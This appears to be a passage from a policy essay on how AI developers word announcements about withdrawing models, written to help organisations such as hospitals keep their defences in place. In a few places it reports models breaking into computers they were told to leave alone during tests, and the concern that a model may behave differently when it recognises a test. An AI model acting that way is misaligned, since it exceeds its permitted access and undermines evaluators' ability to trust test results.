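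A large body of disaster research supports the fourth item. Mileti and Sorensen reviewed it in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (1990) and concluded that a good warning tells people what the hazard is and what to do, where and by when. The circumcision trials, which included repeated counselling, also suggest this, but they can't show how much difference the counselling made.

Developers may worry that people will trust them less if they admit what they don't know. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), with five experiments on 5,780 people. Giving a numerical range around a figure reduced trust only slightly, while vague verbal statements of uncertainty reduced it more. So a developer should probably write "between 2% and 6% of trials" instead of "our estimates are uncertain".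 The experiments used topics such as unemployment and migration, and people may react differently when the number concerns an attack on them.

The last two items rest on judgment. With a condition for return, people know that the withdrawal may be temporary, and outsiders can notice if the developer later ignores the condition. In April 2023, Italy's data protection authority published a list of changes OpenAI had to make to bring ChatGPT back. This shows that conditions can be published, but nobody measured whether publishing them made Italians more careful. A security team can use the date of the next update to schedule a review of its own plans. Without a date, silence could mean that the developer has fixed the problem or that it has stopped working on it.

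None of this research used announcements about AI models. The survey experiment with an invented developer, described earlier, could compare announcements with and without each item.

### How the real texts compare

OpenAI's comments on GPT-6.1 Astra were partly a response to a Wall Street Journal story. According to Ray, the company confirmed the decision after the story appeared. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, still covered the first item well. Kanchwala reports that Jain named the model and the two evaluations on which it had done worse than its predecessor.

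OpenAI's statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which made the headlines, was less helpful. Both this phrase and the comparison with the predecessor encourage readers to assume that the predecessor is safe, although OpenAI had rated it "Critical" for hacking. Jain's two reasons were useful to a customer about to hand work to an AI agent, but a hospital could not tell from them whether attackers had lost anything.

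Headlines also gave readers different impressions of how final the decision was. Ray's described OpenAI as *shelving* the model and Kanchwala's as *scrapping* the launch, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) suggested a delay. OpenAI had cancelled that version, but a stronger Astra followed within weeks, so "holds off" gave people planning defenses a better idea of what to expect. OpenAI could have cleared this up with one sentence about what would come next.

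OpenAI had already published a much better statement of what it didn't know, though about a model it was selling. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's tests and risks. On September 9, six days after the launch, the company added a note explaining that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 400 test runs. A model with a true failure rate of 0.75% would produce that result about 5% of the time (0.9925^400 ≈ 0.05), so the clean result is compatible with any failure rate up to about 0.75%. At that rate, a hospital whose agents carry out 10,000 tasks a month could still see 75 failures a month. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble the hospital's work and that the model behaves the same way when it recognizes a test. OpenAI warns in its note that readers should take the model's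 awareness of tests into account.

OpenAI put the note in a dated list of changes, which also shows that the company corrected some health test scores on September 22 after finding a mistake in the setup. Keeping such a list is good practice, and a withdrawal notice could include one too. But few hospital managers read a system card's change log, so the warning should also appear in the announcement.

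The words "for now" in AFP's report on Google's Gemini 4 Argon at least discourage people from thinking the danger has gone for good, but they give no date or condition. The stated reason, "safety concerns", is too broad to act on. A hospital should review its patching if the concern is hacking, or how closely its staff supervise AI agents if the concern is deception.

Anthropic was more specific about Claude Mythos Preview. It named hacking ability as the reason for the restriction and gave one group, the organizations in Project Glasswing, a job to do. Anthropic's later post, *discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, states the scope of its findings well. Researchers had used the model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. They also found a new way to attack a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, with fewer rounds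 of scrambling than the version people use. Anthropic explained that the findings "do not currently affect any production systems". Anyone who heard only that AI had attacked AES would have worried too much. The word "currently" is also useful because it makes clear that this could change.

The joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on December 5 is about withheld findings, not a withdrawn model, but it raises the same problem. While testing unreleased models, researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement does well on several items:

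- **What is unaffected.** The weaknesses don't affect the new post-quantum standards, which the US standards institute NIST chose to withstand quantum computers, and they have nothing to do with Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography.
- **What remains.** The weaknesses have always existed, and other laboratories do research too, so keeping the findings secret doesn't remove the danger.
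- **Who should act.** Everyone should follow the steps that the National Security Agency (NSA) has laid out. The two companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027.

The companies did not name the weak cryptography, describe their methods or say when they would disclose more. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the NSA hadn't named the affected systems either. So a hospital can't tell from these statements whether its own systems are affected. It can still act, because the remedy is the same either way. NIST (2026) advised organizations to speed up their move to the new standards, starting with high-risk and critical systems. An announcement can leave out a dangerous detail without causing false reassurance if it gives instructions that people can follow without knowing that detail.

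### One announcement, written twice

Larkfield and its Heron models are invented. Here is how the company might announce a cancellation if it mainly wanted to reassure people:

> Larkfield has decided not to release Heron 4 after testing found behavior that fell short of our high standards. Safety always comes first at Larkfield. Our rigorous process worked exactly as it should, and customers can continue to use Heron 3 with confidence.

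Everything in it could be true. The second version covers the seven items:

> We will not release Heron 4, which we had planned to launch on May 12. In 31 of 400 tests, it broke into computers that we had told it to leave alone. Heron 3, which is on sale, did this in 9 of 400. As far as we know, no customer or outside attacker has had Heron 4, so our decision prevents a new danger but does not reduce the ones you already face. Heron 3 and other companies' models can still find and exploit software flaws. We ask you not to slow down your patching or monitoring and, if Heron 3 can act on your systems, to have a person approve any step that changes accounts or deletes data. We don't yet know why Heron 4 did worse, or how often either model would break into computers outside our tests. We are keeping Heron 4 on isolated computers to find out. We will release a successor only if it breaks into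 computers we told it to leave alone in fewer than 4 of 400 new tests and an outside laboratory gets a similar result. We will post our next update on June 9, even if we have nothing new to report.

The revised announcement replaces "fell short of our high standards" with a description of what the model did. Customers can now compare the fault with the way they use AI, and a company that never gives a model access to its network can see that this one poses little risk to it. The figures for Heron 3 are probably the most uncomfortable addition for Larkfield, since they show that the product on sale has a milder form of the same fault. They also do the most to prevent customers from inferring that Heron 3 is safe because the other model was withdrawn.

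The sentences about safety coming first and the process working are gone. They are promotional, and catching one model is weak evidence that the process works.

Two instructions replaced "with confidence": security teams should change nothing, and customers who let Heron 3 act on their systems should add a check if they don't already have one. The first instruction directly addresses the mistake that a reassuring headline encourages, though it may seem unnecessary. It belongs near the top because journalists will shorten the text and many people will read only the first few lines.

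The phrase "as far as we know" allows for the possibility that someone stole the model. Larkfield also admits that it still has Heron 4, so nobody will take "not release" to mean "delete". The condition for a successor is a fixed number because a promise to do no worse than Heron 3 would make a faulty product the standard. Four in 400 is still an arbitrary limit. The condition requires new tests and an outside laboratory because a developer could train its next model to do well on this particular test.

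The exact version is more than four times as long as the reassuring one. Larkfield could shorten it for social media to "We've cancelled Heron 4. This doesn't make current models safer, so keep your defenses as they are", with a link to the full version.

### When can an organization lower a control?

Even a perfect announcement can't tell a hospital what to do about every control, because the developer doesn't know the hospital's network. The hospital needs its own rule. It should lower a control because of a withdrawal only if it can answer yes to all four of these questions:

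1. Did the withdrawal take something away from the attackers, or the faulty system, that this control guards against?
2. Will they lack a substitute that works about as well?
3. Is the saving larger than the extra harm, including harm to patients, over the whole time the control will be down?
4. Has somebody set a date to review the decision and made sure that the control can come back?

The third question needs a calculation. The earlier example of delayed patching compared one week's saving with one week's risk, but a control that somebody has switched off also takes time and money to restore. Let c be what the control costs each week, b the harm it prevents each week at the old level of danger, and x the share of that harm that the withdrawal removes. The danger returns after T weeks, it then takes L weeks to restore the control, and restoring it costs R. Dropping the control gains

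gain = c(T + L) − b(1 − x)T − bL − R

The first term is the money saved, the second is the harm during the quiet period, and the third is the harm after the danger returns but before the control is restored.

In August 2026, more than 100 companies warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI, and hospitals were among those at risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Suppose our hospital responded by paying a contractor $6,000 a week to watch its network at night, and this monitoring prevents $9,000 a week in expected harm. Then OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, and the finance department asks whether the hospital can end the contract.

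The answer to the first question is no. Attackers never had GPT-6.1 Astra, so x is zero. If the hospital ended the contract for seven weeks and took three more to rehire the contractor, at a cost of $5,000, it would save $60,000 in fees. But it would lose $63,000 in the first seven weeks and $27,000 in the next three, so after the rehiring cost it would be $35,000 worse off.

Dropping the watch would be worthwhile if the withdrawal removed more than a third of the harm, or about 56% after counting the cost and delay of restoring the watch. No single model is likely to account for that much of the danger to a hospital when several comparable ones are available.

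If the announcement is too vague to estimate x, the hospital should assume x is zero. In this example, keeping the watch when x is 70% would waste $9,100, while dropping it when x is zero would cost almost four times as much. The default would be different for a very expensive control that prevents little harm, but the hospital should probably have dropped such a control before the withdrawal.

The rule sometimes allows a hospital to relax its checks. Suppose an update makes the hospital's AI scheduling agent unreliable, so staff start checking every appointment it books. The checks cost $4,000 a week and prevent $5,000 of harm a week. The supplier then withdraws the update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and the hospital confirms that its own copy has changed. If this removes 90% of the harm, $500 of harm a week remains. Staff can stop checking every appointment and start again the day the next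 update arrives. The hospital gains $13,000 over four weeks, after allowing $1,000 to restart the checks. It would be sensible to keep checking a small sample, because the 90% is an estimate.

### What an exact announcement costs

More detail about remaining dangers could frighten people into bad decisions. On December 2, three days before the joint statement, US agencies announced that the companies' discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography. The same day, the NSA urged those responsible for the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Both messages can be right, because replacing encryption takes years and the NSA said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. But someone who read both that day could understandably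 be confused.

The government's encryption warnings confused some people. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but said businesses should still move quickly. Matishak and Martin add that it wasn't clear whether the agencies were referring to Anthropic's research on lattice cryptography, published a few days earlier. The companies settled that point on December 5. The confusion seems to have arisen more because the warnings didn't state their scope than because they gave too much detail, so an exact announcement might have caused less alarm.

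People who hear too many warnings may stop listening. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms. A typical increase in that share was associated with 12–29% more deaths. If every model withdrawal came with an urgent call to action, security teams might start ignoring those calls too.

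Developers can reduce this problem by saving urgent language for cases in which somebody has to do something new. A hospital told to keep its defenses as they are has nothing extra to do, and it can't really call the advice a false alarm if no attack follows. Deadlines are riskier, because if the months mentioned in the August letter pass without a wave of attacks on hospitals, the next such letter may get less attention, even if attacks failed because of the defenses called for in August.

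A hospital that keeps reading that other models are just as dangerous might decide that defense is hopeless. *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) combined the results of many experiments on frightening health messages and found that strong fear changed behavior most when the message also convinced people that they could do something effective. Without that, strong fear tended to produce denial and avoidance. This is another reason to put an instruction that readers can follow beside each remaining danger, such as installing a fix, which closes a flaw no matter which model an attacker used to find it.

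A developer that calls a model too dangerous to release is also advertising how powerful it is. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) noted that both companies were trying to convince investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models weren't unacceptably risky. The first aim encourages a developer to play up a model's power and the second to play down its risk, and neither gives a hospital the information it needs. Reporting a test result with its comparison, as Larkfield did, leaves less room for boasting than adjectives do, and outside testers can check the result.

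Attackers also read announcements. An announcement shouldn't include a method for breaking into a system, but even the news that a weakness exists can help attackers, because they then know that a search is worthwhile. The companies behind the joint statement accepted that risk and withheld the details. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good argument for doing the research and warning people to move, but it doesn't settle how much to publish. A reasonable test is whether defenders could act differently if they had the extra detail. Naming the weakest system mostly helps attackers if the remedy is the same for every affected system, but withholding the name could do more harm than good if defenders have to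 choose which of a thousand systems to replace first.

The exact version could lead to fewer or quieter withdrawals, because it requires a company to publish a fault in a product it is still selling. A developer that expected to lose customers might cancel the model without telling anyone, give a commercial reason, or release it after all. Releasing it would be worse than some false reassurance. To reduce this risk, the developer could state what it withdrew and what it found, while a public body such as CISA published a short notice on the same day about which dangers remain across all companies' models and what organizations should keep doing. CISA has no product to protect and already advises organizations on what to patch first. It would need to know about the withdrawal beforehand, though, and the public learned of OpenAI's cancellation from a newspaper.
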